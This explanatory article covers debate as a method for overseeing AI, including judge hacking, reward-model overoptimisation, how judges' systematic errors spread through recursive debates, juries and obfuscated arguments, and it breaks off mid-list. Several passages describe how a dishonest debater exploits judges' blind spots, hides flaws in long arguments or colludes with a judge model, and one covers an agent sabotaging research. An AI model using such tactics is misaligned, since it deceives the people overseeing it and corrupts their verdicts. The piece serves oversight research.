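# Does a stronger critic make the judge of an AI debate more or less accurate?

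## Debate, judges and what optimisation does to a measure

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work a human cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue about a question, and a judge, either a human or a weaker AI model, decides which one wins. During training the verdict is the reward, so each system gradually shifts towards the kinds of argument that have been winning. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced the method in *AI safety via debate* as a way to get honest answers from systems far more capable than their overseers.

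The players are rewarded for winning the judge's verdict, and only indirectly for being right. As they get better at winning, the optimisation pressure on the judge increases, and its verdicts may become more or less accurate. Better players may bring out evidence that the judge would have missed, but they may also learn where the judge makes mistakes and exploit those mistakes to win, which is called judge hacking.

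### The debate game

In the simplest form of debate, two debaters see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, and each debater maximises its own chance of winning. After training, the system can give its answer without a debate.

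Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second says that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after any of these statements might have decided differently. The debate ends when one side has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge has then followed a single path through a very large tree of possible arguments, and that path is good evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters chose their strongest arguments.

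The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, the best strategy for both players is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and stronger players lead to better verdicts. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical question. They support it with a small experiment on MNIST images of handwritten digits and an analogy from complexity theory, in which perfect play lets a limited judge settle questions far harder than it could settle alone.

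The judge in that experiment was an image classifier trained to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen non-black pixels, then frozen before the debates. Two debaters saw the whole image, one assigned to be honest and the other to lie. Each named a digit, and they took turns revealing pixels. They chose each move by searching 10,000 simulated continuations with full access to the judge. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels and 88.9% of the time from six pixels chosen in debate. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. These gains depended on making the liar commit to one false digit in advance. When the liar could change its digit as pixels appeared, the honest debater won only 74.4% of six-pixel games and 59.7% of four-pixel games.

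Optimisation also changed the kind of mistake the judge made. Its errors on random pixels were spread fairly widely over the digits, while the successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9, with a 5 easily passing for an 8 and a 4 for a 9. The search had found systematic errors, which asking the judge again does not remove. Accuracy still rose a great deal, but the test favoured the honest debater in one respect. Debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about their colour, whereas in a debate held in language they could also make false statements.

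Irving and colleagues list other ways debate could fail. A judge may cling to a prior belief regardless of what the debaters say. If one debater is much stronger than the other, it may tell lies that its opponent cannot refute, so Irving and colleagues favour self-play, where one model plays both sides. Training may also cycle, with debaters learning to be honest, forgetting how to expose lies because they no longer practise it, and then losing to a debater that lies.

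In the 2018 game, no debater has to lie, because each may agree with its opponent's answer. Later versions often remove that option. Some assign each debater one side of a two-answer question, so one of them must defend a falsehood. In others, a proposer offers an answer and a critic argues against it. If the critic is rewarded only when the judge rejects the answer, it can win against a right answer only if the judge makes a mistake, so it has an incentive to mislead the judge. The zero-sum payoff rewards persuasive objections, and it depends on the judge whether those objections are also true.

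Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer, the judge may question it, and nobody argues back. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) credits Julian Michael and colleagues with introducing this set-up in 2023. In the common version, the consultant is randomly assigned the right or the wrong answer to defend; in open consultancy, the consultant chooses. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) concedes that random assignment makes consultancy a weak baseline, because half the time the judge hears only the case for the wrong answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites an experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

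### Goodhart's law and the curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. The usual wording today is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Debate training turns the judge's verdict, a measure of whether an answer is right, into a target.

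In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak version of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong version, in which it does harm. They prove that which version applies depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, with long tails (rare but enormous discrepancies) favouring the strong version.

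Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Their proxy was a reward model, a network that scores answers by predicting which of two a human would prefer. Human labels cost too much for an experiment of that size, so they used the scores of a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the measure of true quality. They trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the large model. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked how the large model's score changed.

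They applied the pressure in two ways. Best-of-N draws N answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning updates the model itself, step by step, towards answers that score well. In both cases they measured how far the outputs had moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the optimised model's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more probable each output has become than it was under the starting model. With d for the square root of that divergence, the true score R followed these curves:

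- Best-of-N: R = d(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

Here a and b are constants fitted for each proxy and each method. The constant a sets how fast true quality rises at first, and b sets how strongly the proxy's errors then reduce it.

With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the best-of-N formula gives a true score of 1.6 at d = 2. The score peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, then falls to 1.6 at d = 8 and zero at d = 10. At that point the optimised model is no better than the one it started from, and beyond it the model is worse. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the reinforcement-learning curve peaks at about d = 2.7 and reaches zero at about d = 7.4. Whatever the coefficients, the score returns to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-N and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

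Distances of this size are hard to reach by sampling. The KL divergence for best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N. At N = 60,000, the largest value Gao and colleagues tried, this is about 10, which gives a d of about 3.2. Reaching d = 5 would take roughly 200 billion samples per question. This does not show that best-of-N is gentler than reinforcement learning, which needs a far larger divergence to produce the same improvement or damage. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare optimisation pressure across methods.

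Two of their findings about size bear on debate. Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so a better judge of quality withstood more optimisation. Among the models being optimised, one with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and true score was nearly the same. This suggests that stronger players do not exploit a judge faster, but it is weak evidence because only two sizes were tested.

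Gao and colleagues attribute the curve's downturn mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces outputs for which the proxy's learned associations no longer hold. Longer answers may have been better in the training data, for example, but the proxy keeps scoring longer answers higher after extra length has stopped improving them. This is one of four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in 2018, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary noise. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, with both normally distributed and equally variable, then half of every gain in the proxy score is real and half is luck, so true quality rises less than the score but never falls. In causal Goodhart, the proxy rewards a feature that merely accompanies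 quality, such as length in answers that are long because they are informative.

Adversarial Goodhart, where the optimised system actively manipulates the proxy, is the mechanism closest to what a debater does. Gao and colleagues did not expect their experiments to capture this, because they thought their models were too weak to attempt it, and they cautioned that the curves might break down once models could. Their set-up also has only one optimiser, as consultancy does. Debate adds a critic who argues the other side to the same judge, and the 2022 paper has no formula for the result. The curves are a reasonable expectation for what happens when one player tries to persuade a judge unopposed.

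Later work has tested how general the pattern is. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much the quantity of preference data matters. In their model, the achievable gain in true quality grows with the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the KL divergence and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The number of comparisons limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about any others. The best anyone can do is pick the best of those answers, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. Their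 formula explained 97% to 99% of the variance in experiments where a 70-billion-parameter model stood in for humans.

Once the amount of data limits the gain, doubling the gain means raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. A language model acting as judge has no such count of comparisons, but a similar limit should apply. Optimisation can improve true quality only as far as the judge has the information to recognise it.

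### Three meanings of "over time"

Claims that debate gets better or worse "over time" can refer to quite different processes.

One is adding rounds to a single debate, so that the same judge reads more argument from the same players before deciding. Irving and colleagues propose checking for convergence by asking the judge's opinion after each statement. If every new statement still changes the verdict at the end, the debate has not converged.

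Another is continued training against a frozen judge, one that stays fixed while the players learn. The Gao curves describe this process. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) train a proposer and a critic this way in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). A debate that converges over its rounds with the current players may stop converging after another thousand training steps, because the players will have learned more about the judge.

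Developers may also retrain the judge over successive generations, each time on the players' latest outputs. Gao and colleagues derived the expected benefit of doing this for reward models. Covering the distance d in k equal stages, each with a fresh proxy, gives a final true score that is b·d·log k higher than one long run gives. In the example above with a = 1 and b = 0.5, a single run to d = 7.4 ends at zero, while two stages covering the same distance end at about 2.6. The derivation assumes that a and b stay constant across stages and that distances add up. Under these assumptions, retraining does not change the losses from ordinary noise.

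Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such generations with small models. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, though here too a larger reward model stood in for the human. Overoptimisation shrank from one generation to the next, roughly as the formula predicts, especially when each new reward model was trained on all the data so far instead of only the latest batch. For most methods the gains dwindled after the third generation, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every design. As in the 2022 experiments, each reward model had only one optimiser acting on it.

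### Measuring the judge and the proposer

Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that agree with the known correct answer. Proposer accuracy is the share of the proposer's answers that are correct, whatever the verdict. Proposer accuracy can rise while judge accuracy falls, for example if the proposer improves at mathematics but the judge becomes less able to tell its correct answers from its wrong ones.

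Judge accuracy has a well-known weakness when most answers fall on one side. If 90 of 100 answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything is 90% accurate and knows nothing. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which the biochemist Brian Matthews introduced in 1975 for predictions of protein structure, guards against this. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for random guessing, as *An Overview of General Performance Metrics of Binary Classifier Systems* (2014) explains, and its formula uses all four possible outcomes:

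MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN is the number of correct answers it rejects.

Suppose a proposer gives 100 answers, of which 60 are correct. The table shows three invented judges.

| Judge | Correct answers accepted (of 60) | Wrong answers accepted (of 40) | Judge accuracy | MCC |
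|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not fooled by either player | 50 | 10 | 80% | 0.58 |
| Fooled by the proposer | 58 | 35 | 63% | 0.18 |
| Fooled by the critic | 12 | 2 | 50% | 0.21 |

For the judge in the top row, the formula gives (50 × 30 − 10 × 10) / √(60 × 60 × 40 × 40), which is 1,400 / 2,400. Proposer accuracy is 60% in every row. The judge fooled by the proposer is 63% accurate, three points better than a judge that accepts everything, and its low MCC shows that its verdicts are only weakly correlated with whether the answers are correct. The judge fooled by the critic instead rejects most of the correct answers. MCC falls almost equally far in both cases, so one also needs the acceptance rate, which is 93% for the first judge and 14% for the second, to tell which debater has fooled the judge.

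Kenton and colleagues chose MCC because it detects hacking in either direction, and they define reward hacking as a decline in the judge's MCC during training. But MCC can also fall because the proposer improves. If the judge in the top row still accepts five-sixths of correct answers and a quarter of wrong ones, but the proposer improves until 90 of its 100 answers are correct, MCC drops from 0.58 to 0.42 even though the judge is no easier to fool. A falling MCC is therefore stronger evidence of hacking when proposer accuracy is flat or also falling.

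### The case against judge accuracy

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that judge accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. A training method should reward an AI system for telling the truth, but a judge can be accurate for unrelated reasons. In the paper's hypothetical OpenTrust protocol, the AI system picks an answer and the judge always believes it. When allowed to choose which answer to defend on a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct one over 90% of the time. A judge who believed everything would therefore also score above 90% without exercising any oversight.

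Their replacement is the agent score difference. It compares how far the judge believes a system arguing for the true answer with how far the judge believes the same system arguing for the false one:

Agent score difference = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

If the judge believes the truthful system with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the difference in log probability is about 0.29. The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1 because they come from separate conversations. Under OpenTrust, both are 1 and the difference is zero, which is the right score for a protocol that gives the system no reason to be honest. In a debate where identical debaters speak simultaneously, the judge reads the same transcript whichever side counts as "the system", so the measure reduces to a form of judge accuracy. This doesn't hold for consultancy, so they argue that earlier comparisons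 of debate with consultancy used an incorrect baseline.

Their own trial used only 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the sole judge. On a version of the measure with a maximum of 2, the debate protocols scored between 1.37 and 1.42 and the consultancy protocols between 0.28 and 0.37. A judge who answered with no help scored 1.24, so debate's large lead over consultancy came more from consultants lowering the score than from debaters raising it. Going from two turns to four made no significant difference, though extra turns may not help much on problems this easy.

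The measure has limits. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues instructed models to defend false answers, and a model trained to deceive a particular judge might do so much better. The logarithm can also give a fooled judge the higher score. If one treats the acceptance rates in the table above as probabilities, the judge fooled by neither player scores 1.20 and the judge fooled by the critic scores 1.39, because the second judge accepts 20% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, a ratio of four to one. The squared-error version that the researchers used in their experiments avoids this because it depends on the gap between the two rates. It gives those judges 1.17 and 0.30.

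## How a judge's errors spread through a recursive debate

Recursive debate is used for questions that are too large for the judge to settle at once. The proposer splits its claim into sub-claims that together would establish it, and the critic picks one to dispute. The proposer then splits that one, and this continues until a sub-claim is simple enough for the judge to settle directly. The judge rules only on this last sub-claim, and whoever wins it wins the whole debate. It is called a leaf because it lies at the end of a branch in the tree of possible arguments.

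Suppose the proposer claims that a list of 128 numbers adds up to 5,310, and the judge has time to look up only one of them. The proposer states a total for the first 64 numbers and another for the last 64, and a computer checks that the two add up to 5,310. If the overall total is wrong, at least one of these subtotals is wrong, and an honest critic disputes a wrong one. The proposer then splits that half into two groups of 32, and so on. After seven rounds, they reach a single number, which the judge looks up in the list. If the original total is right, an honest proposer gives only correct subtotals, so the critic can't lead the judge to a false one.

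### Which problems debate can decide

Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that with optimal play, debate lets a polynomial-time judge decide any problem in PSPACE. The number of steps a polynomial-time judge takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve when the same kind of limit applies to its memory but not to its running time. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. Each added bit of memory doubles the number of states the memory can be in, so even a computer with little memory can run a very long computation. Complexity theorists therefore believe, though nobody has proved, that PSPACE contains problems that no polynomial-time judge could solve alone.

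*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) sketches how a debate can reduce the judge's work on a long computation. The proposer claims that the computation ends in the state that means "yes", and states what the memory contained halfway through. If the claim is false, at least one half must contain an error, and the critic says which. The proposer then states what the memory contained halfway through that half, and the process repeats. After 100 rounds, this narrows a computation of 2^100 steps, about a million trillion trillion, to two neighbouring states. The judge only has to check whether a single step leads from one to the other.

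This argument assumes that the players have unlimited computing power, so an honest proposer always knows the true midpoint and an honest critic always knows which half is wrong. Real players have limited computing power, and a dishonest proposer can split an easy question into sub-claims so hard that the critic cannot find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes this problem. The argument also assumes that the judge makes no mistake about the final step. If the judge gets that step wrong, the verdict on all 2^100 steps can be wrong.

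### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also define debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits, from the question and the transcript together, that a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict whatever the dishonest player does. Their main theorem is that the problems for which this number grows only as the logarithm of the question's length, n, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE, except that the computer may also receive a hint of polynomial length that depends on the question's length but not its content.

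In cross-examination, the proposer writes out a whole computation as a circuit, giving the output of every logic gate. The critic points to one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the critic's pointer, the disputed output and the gate's two inputs, a total of log₂(s) + 3 bits for a circuit of s gates, or 23 bits for a million gates. No method can do much better than a logarithm, because any function that depends on all n bits of its input requires at least log₂ n queries. Letting the judge choose its queries at random and err up to a third of the time lowers that minimum by at most three queries.

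Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit question needs only around 20 queries, the base-2 logarithm of a million, however complex the problem. But the exact number does depend on the problem. If the computation that checks the debate needs a circuit of n² gates, where n is the length of the question in bits, their upper bound for a million-bit question is 43.

Each query matters more when there are so few. Of the 23 bits in the million-gate example, 20 only specify where the judge should look, and the other three determine the verdict. A few mistakes may cancel out when an opinion on a large question depends on hundreds of separate judgements, but under cross-examination a single mistake can decide the debate. But a developer who needs so few judgements can put each one to a team of experts. How much this helps depends on the kind of mistake the judge makes.

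### Random and systematic error

A judge that makes a random error, perhaps through inattention, would probably answer correctly if asked again. If the judge is wrong about a leaf 10% of the time, independently each time, the majority of three answers is wrong 2.8% of the time, and the majority of five is wrong 0.9% of the time. Repeating the question doesn't correct a systematic error, because the judge gives the same wrong answer each time.

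During training, random errors sometimes reward the wrong player, but they favour no particular argument, so over many debates they mostly slow learning. Systematic errors reward the same bad arguments every time, so the players learn to make more of them.

*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists several sources of systematic error in human supervision, including prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots. Irving and colleagues singled out belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by one's existing beliefs instead of its logic. Debate is exposed to this bias because the players follow only one path and don't examine whatever they agree on, so the winning argument may depend on premises that both players accept and the human does not. Irving and colleagues also thought that optimal players would probably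 try to influence the bias.

### When a dishonest player picks the branches

Suppose the judge systematically misjudges 1% of leaves, scattered independently through the tree. A dishonest player knows where they are and picks every branch, so it wins if the tree contains even one. For a tree with N leaves, the chance of that is

1 − 0.99^N

A judge who is 99% accurate on single questions could get most debates with 100 or more leaves wrong. The chance of misjudging at least one leaf is 63% for 100 leaves and 72% for 128, the size of the addition example. It exceeds 99.99% for 1,024 leaves, which takes only three more rounds of splitting each question in two. To bring the chance down to 10% at that size, the judge could misjudge only about one leaf in 10,000.

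This is an upper bound, but a dishonest debater in either role could come close to it in the addition game. The rules let the critic pick every branch, so a dishonest critic facing a correct total can go straight to a number that the judge always misreads. A dishonest proposer with a wrong total must put the discrepancy into one half at each round, but it chooses which half. The honest critic has to pick that half because the other one is correct, so the proposer in effect chooses the leaf.

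An honest player does much better if it can choose among several sound arguments. Suppose both players know the judge's weak spots and take turns choosing between two branches, making six choices in total, with the dishonest player choosing last. At each of its turns, the honest player loses only if both branches lead to defeat. The table gives the dishonest player's chance of winning on such a tree, which has 64 leaves.

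| Leaves misjudged | Dishonest player picks every branch | Players take turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47% | below 0.001% |
| 10% | 99.9% | 0.01% |
| 30% | over 99.9% | 14% |
| 45% | over 99.9% | 62% |

When the players take turns, a deeper tree makes the verdict more reliable if the judge misjudges fewer than about 38% of leaves, and less reliable if the judge misjudges more. If the honest player chooses last, the threshold rises to about 62%. These percentages hold only for this simplified tree, in which the honest player always has a second argument that fails independently of the first. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) credits Irving and Askell (2019) with the similar idea that debate usefully amplifies only judges who meet some minimum level of capability.

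Real play could do better than the upper bound because the dishonest player may not know which leaves the judge gets wrong. If it picks branches blindly, it has a 1% chance of reaching a misjudged leaf. Training against a frozen judge gradually removes this protection, much as search did in the 2018 digit experiment.

The judge's errors may also cluster by topic. If the judge misjudges every leaf on 1% of topics and none on the others, 99% of trees contain no misjudged leaf. In the other 1%, the honest player has no good branch to choose, however many arguments it has.

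Results in real play could also be worse than calculated, because the players write the leaves. A dishonest player can word its sub-claims to resemble questions that the judge gets wrong. A 1% error rate on ordinary questions may therefore be a poor predictor of the error rate on questions that come up in the debate.

### Assuming few errors in unknown places

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a change to the rules that would make debate tolerate some systematic error. He models the human judge as an oracle, a box that takes in questions and gives back answers:

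H : X → ΔY

X is the set of questions, Y is the set of answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over answers, since the same person may answer differently on different occasions. Debate is a shortcut for a computation M that would be impractical to run in full. M typically explores a whole tree of questions and uses H's answers at the leaves. The theory assumes that M would give a safe answer if run. But if H makes systematic errors, M can only be safe if it avoids them by using different questions, which Irving considers "a lot to ask".

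He instead assumes that the human, H, makes not too many errors, in unknown places. Formally, H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ. Developers would have to deal separately with errors whose locations they already know.

The new rule, which Irving calls "Bob rejection", gives the critic limited power to overrule the human judge. The critic chooses a classifier that marks certain questions, making up at most a fraction ε of μ. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to the judge, the critic can replace the answer with one of its choice. If both players have unlimited computing power, the proposer can win if and only if it has an argument that holds up against errors on any ε-fraction of questions. If the judge's real errors fit within that limit, an honest critic can mark those questions and correct the answers, so a false claim can no longer win by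 leading the judge to a mistake.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposer who claims that a statistical assumption is justified because most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. If the proposer says that 66 of them do, its conclusion can withstand many mistakes about individual papers, but if it says that 50 do, one mistake overturns it. Under this rule, if ε is 5%, measured over these 99 papers, the critic can rewrite the verdicts on four of them. The proposer with 66 papers still has 62 and wins, but the proposer with 50 is left with 46 and loses, even if all 50 are sound. An honest proposer in the addition game would also lose, because one rewritten number makes the total wrong. The rule therefore protects against false claims but also rejects true ones that have only fragile support.

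Li and colleagues also show that recursion weakens a critic with too little computing power to find the flaw directly, because it has to sample. If the claim about the 66 papers is false, at least 17 of them do not support the assumption. A critic that disputes one of the 66 at random therefore has about a one-in-four chance of picking a false sub-claim. If the odds are the same at every level, the chance of still being on a false sub-claim after five levels may be as low as 1 in 1,024. Li and colleagues solve this by running the debate many times, and they prove that no protocol that treats the human as a black box can use substantially fewer queries.

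However, their analysis takes the human's answers as given, and repeating the debate is much less informative if some of those answers are wrong. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true leaves, an honest proposer will lose about ten debates in a thousand. A dishonest one may lose only about eleven, so the two are hard to tell apart.

Irving's main worry is the choice of μ. It could be a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally answer, or the distribution of leaves that trained debaters produce, and the two may be very different. Debaters could concentrate on strange questions that make up less than a fraction ε of the natural distribution, so a human who is rarely wrong about ordinary questions might be wrong about most of the questions in the debate. Developers can watch trained debaters play to see which questions they produce, but they still have to assume that the human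 answers enough of them correctly.

The classifier is also too large for the critic to write down. Irving proposes saving a copy of the critic at the start and asking it whether it would reject the human's answer to each question. The copy returns to its saved state after each question, so its answers cannot depend on earlier ones. Testing it on questions drawn from μ shows whether it rejects too many answers. This version requires the critic to have worked out a great deal in advance, and Irving is not sure how to avoid that.

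Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI alignment, asked in a comment how anyone could know what value to give ε. Irving wanted assumptions that experiments can verify, but many of the questions that matter have no known right answers against which to check the human's. Irving replied that more effort can sometimes produce more accurate answers, for example by using a larger team with more expertise and time. Comparing these with ordinary answers would give some information about ε, provided that μ is known. If that isn't possible, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it a little. He admitted that this option "isn't amazing". Developers would learn the largest error rate that a useful system can tolerate, but the human's real error rate could be higher.

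Wei Dai also doubted that many hard questions have arguments robust enough to survive the rule. He compared the human to an oracle that knows whether any computer program will eventually stop. The answers relevant to one program are a tiny fraction of all the answers the oracle could give, so the critic could rewrite every relevant answer and stay within its limit. He was unsure how far the comparison applies, and he asked whether the critic picks its classifier after seeing the question, which it does in the version with the saved copy. Irving replied only about the value of ε.

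Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought human error needs a much more complex model. People make more mistakes when they are tired or rushed, and many of those mistakes are close to random, but manipulation can produce errors in a predictable direction. A single value of ε does not distinguish between these kinds of error.

### What a safety case asks of the human judge

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. It covers an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. They argue that debate training has taught the agent to debate well, that debating well means being mostly honest, that the agent will stay honest in use, and that the setting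 can tolerate some errors.

The second of these claims depends on the judge. Buhl and colleagues compare the agent's answers with those of an imaginary full debate, which would follow every possible argument and have judges rule on every path. The judges here are AI models that simulate human judgement. Random errors should "wash out" over training, so the safety case needs to limit only the systematic errors in the human judgements and in the AI's simulation of them. These two kinds of error can add up. If each affects 1% of leaves and they affect different leaves, the judge misjudges 2% of leaves, and the upper bound for a tree of 128 leaves rises from 72% to 92%.

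Buhl and colleagues suggest using trial debates to check the human judgements. In mathematics and similar fields, researchers can compare verdicts with known answers, though people may judge differently where no such answers exist. In other fields, researchers can only check whether the verdicts look reasonable and avoid known biases, so they would miss biases that nobody has identified. Buhl and colleagues also do not specify how much systematic error is "low enough".

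Their main worry about the simulation is that the judge model might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps by colluding with the agent in training. Since the judge does not need to be superhuman, developers might be able to show that it cannot do this. It is an open question whether developers could still show this for a sufficiently capable judge.

When judges see only single leaves, a dishonest debater could define the same term differently in different sub-claims, so that each looks correct while the argument as a whole is invalid. The judges might never notice the inconsistency, even in the imaginary full debate. Cross-examination can catch this because it penalises a debater for contradicting itself.

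The plan also includes a check on the agent's finished research papers, in which a separately trained version of the model debates each paper several times and developers use the paper only if it passes every time. This works well against random error. If each debate has an independent 50% chance of exposing a false paper, only about one false paper in a thousand will pass ten debates. But if the judge consistently misses the flaw, the paper will pass all ten. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the agent could get a false paper through if it could find a flaw that the judge reliably misses or reliably manipulate the judge, and they rely on threat modelling to argue that it couldn't do either. They expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the safety case, and don't think anyone could make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques.

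### Juries

Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges might be better than one judge. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) take up the idea in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. According to the summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), they argue that a judge's systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury may reduce this risk because its members are less likely to make the same mistakes. If the jurors share a bias, however, the majority vote preserves it, and adding more jurors does not help.

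In the tree of 128 leaves, a jury helps much less when its members make the same errors. Suppose each of three jurors systematically misjudges 1% of leaves, independently of the others. A majority is then wrong on only 0.03% of leaves, and the chance that the tree contains at least one such leaf is about 4%, compared with 72% for a single juror's errors. If half of each juror's errors are common to all three, the chance rises to about 48%. Expanding the jury to seven lowers it only to 47%, because all seven still misjudge the same 0.5% of leaves.

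Voudouris and colleagues leave open several questions about jury design, including how to use jurors' confidence, whether jurors should deliberate, and whether to mix humans with AI models. Carro and colleagues have since tested some of these designs, with mixed results. Voudouris and colleagues also argue that a jury must be reliable on every claim a dishonest debater could lead it to, so a low average error rate on claims researchers chose in advance is not enough.

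## Prover-estimator debate, designed for a judge who cannot follow the whole argument

A jury helps when the judge gets the disputed leaf wrong. But even if the judge would be right about every leaf, a debate can fail because nobody can lead the judge to the faulty one. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported this failure in debates between people and called it the obfuscated-arguments problem. Prover-estimator debate is a set of rules designed to overcome it.

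### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions, such as ones about icebergs and a ball on a string. They accepted only judges who passed a short test of critical reasoning and got at least one easy physics question wrong. Dishonest debaters found several tricks, such as changing the meaning of an ambiguous statement halfway through the debate, and new rules dealt with most of them.

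The exception was a long argument whose conclusion both debaters know is false, though neither knows which step is wrong. The honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can make the same reply to a sound argument, so the judge hears much the same debate in both cases.

Suppose a false claim depends on 100 steps, exactly one of which is flawed. A judge who checks one step at random misses the flaw 99% of the time, and the dishonest proposer wins. The judge would have to check 50 steps for an even chance of finding the flaw. Correct steps are also weak evidence that the whole argument is sound. If the judge initially thinks the argument is equally likely to have one flaw or none, finding one correct step raises its confidence that there is no flaw from 50% to 50.3%, and finding 50 raises it only to 67%. These figures assume the judge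 makes no mistakes about the steps it checks, so a more accurate judge of single steps would not help.

More capable debaters help only if they can find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody has factored. A quick test shows that it is not prime, so both debaters know it has factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. To know which half to dispute at every split, the honest debater would have to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would cause trouble in practice, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing whether they exist. They think the physics arguments are harder to tell from honest ones.

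Such arguments are easy to construct. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Because F is false, exactly one of these is false, and the debater doesn't need to know which. Barnes and Christiano show how to split each assertion again so that exactly one of four is false, then one of eight, and so on. After seven rounds of splitting, the false assertion is equally likely to be any of 128.

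Barnes and Christiano believed they could build such arguments for every physics question they had studied, but they had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws. They concluded that debate can be trusted only when an argument is either small enough to search for a single flaw or robust enough that it is wrong only if it has many flaws. Later protocols have tried both approaches.

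### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the proposer to write out its complete argument in steps that a person could check given enough time. The critic then points to one faulty step for the judge to check, as in cross-examination. In the example above, the critic goes through all 100 steps and finds the flaw.

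For an argument of T steps, the honest player's work grows only as T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, the number of human judgements does not grow with T. But the argument must be short enough to write down, whereas recursive debate was meant for arguments too long to write down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open what happens if the judge answers some questions wrongly.

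### The turns and the payments

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* keeps the recursion but changes what the players dispute. The proposer, which the paper calls the prover, still splits the claim. An estimator takes the critic's place, and its only task is to say how likely each claim is to be true. The debate goes as follows:

1. The proposer answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the right answer is yes.
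2. The proposer says whether this probability is too low, too high or about right, then splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how the truth of one depends on the truth of the others.
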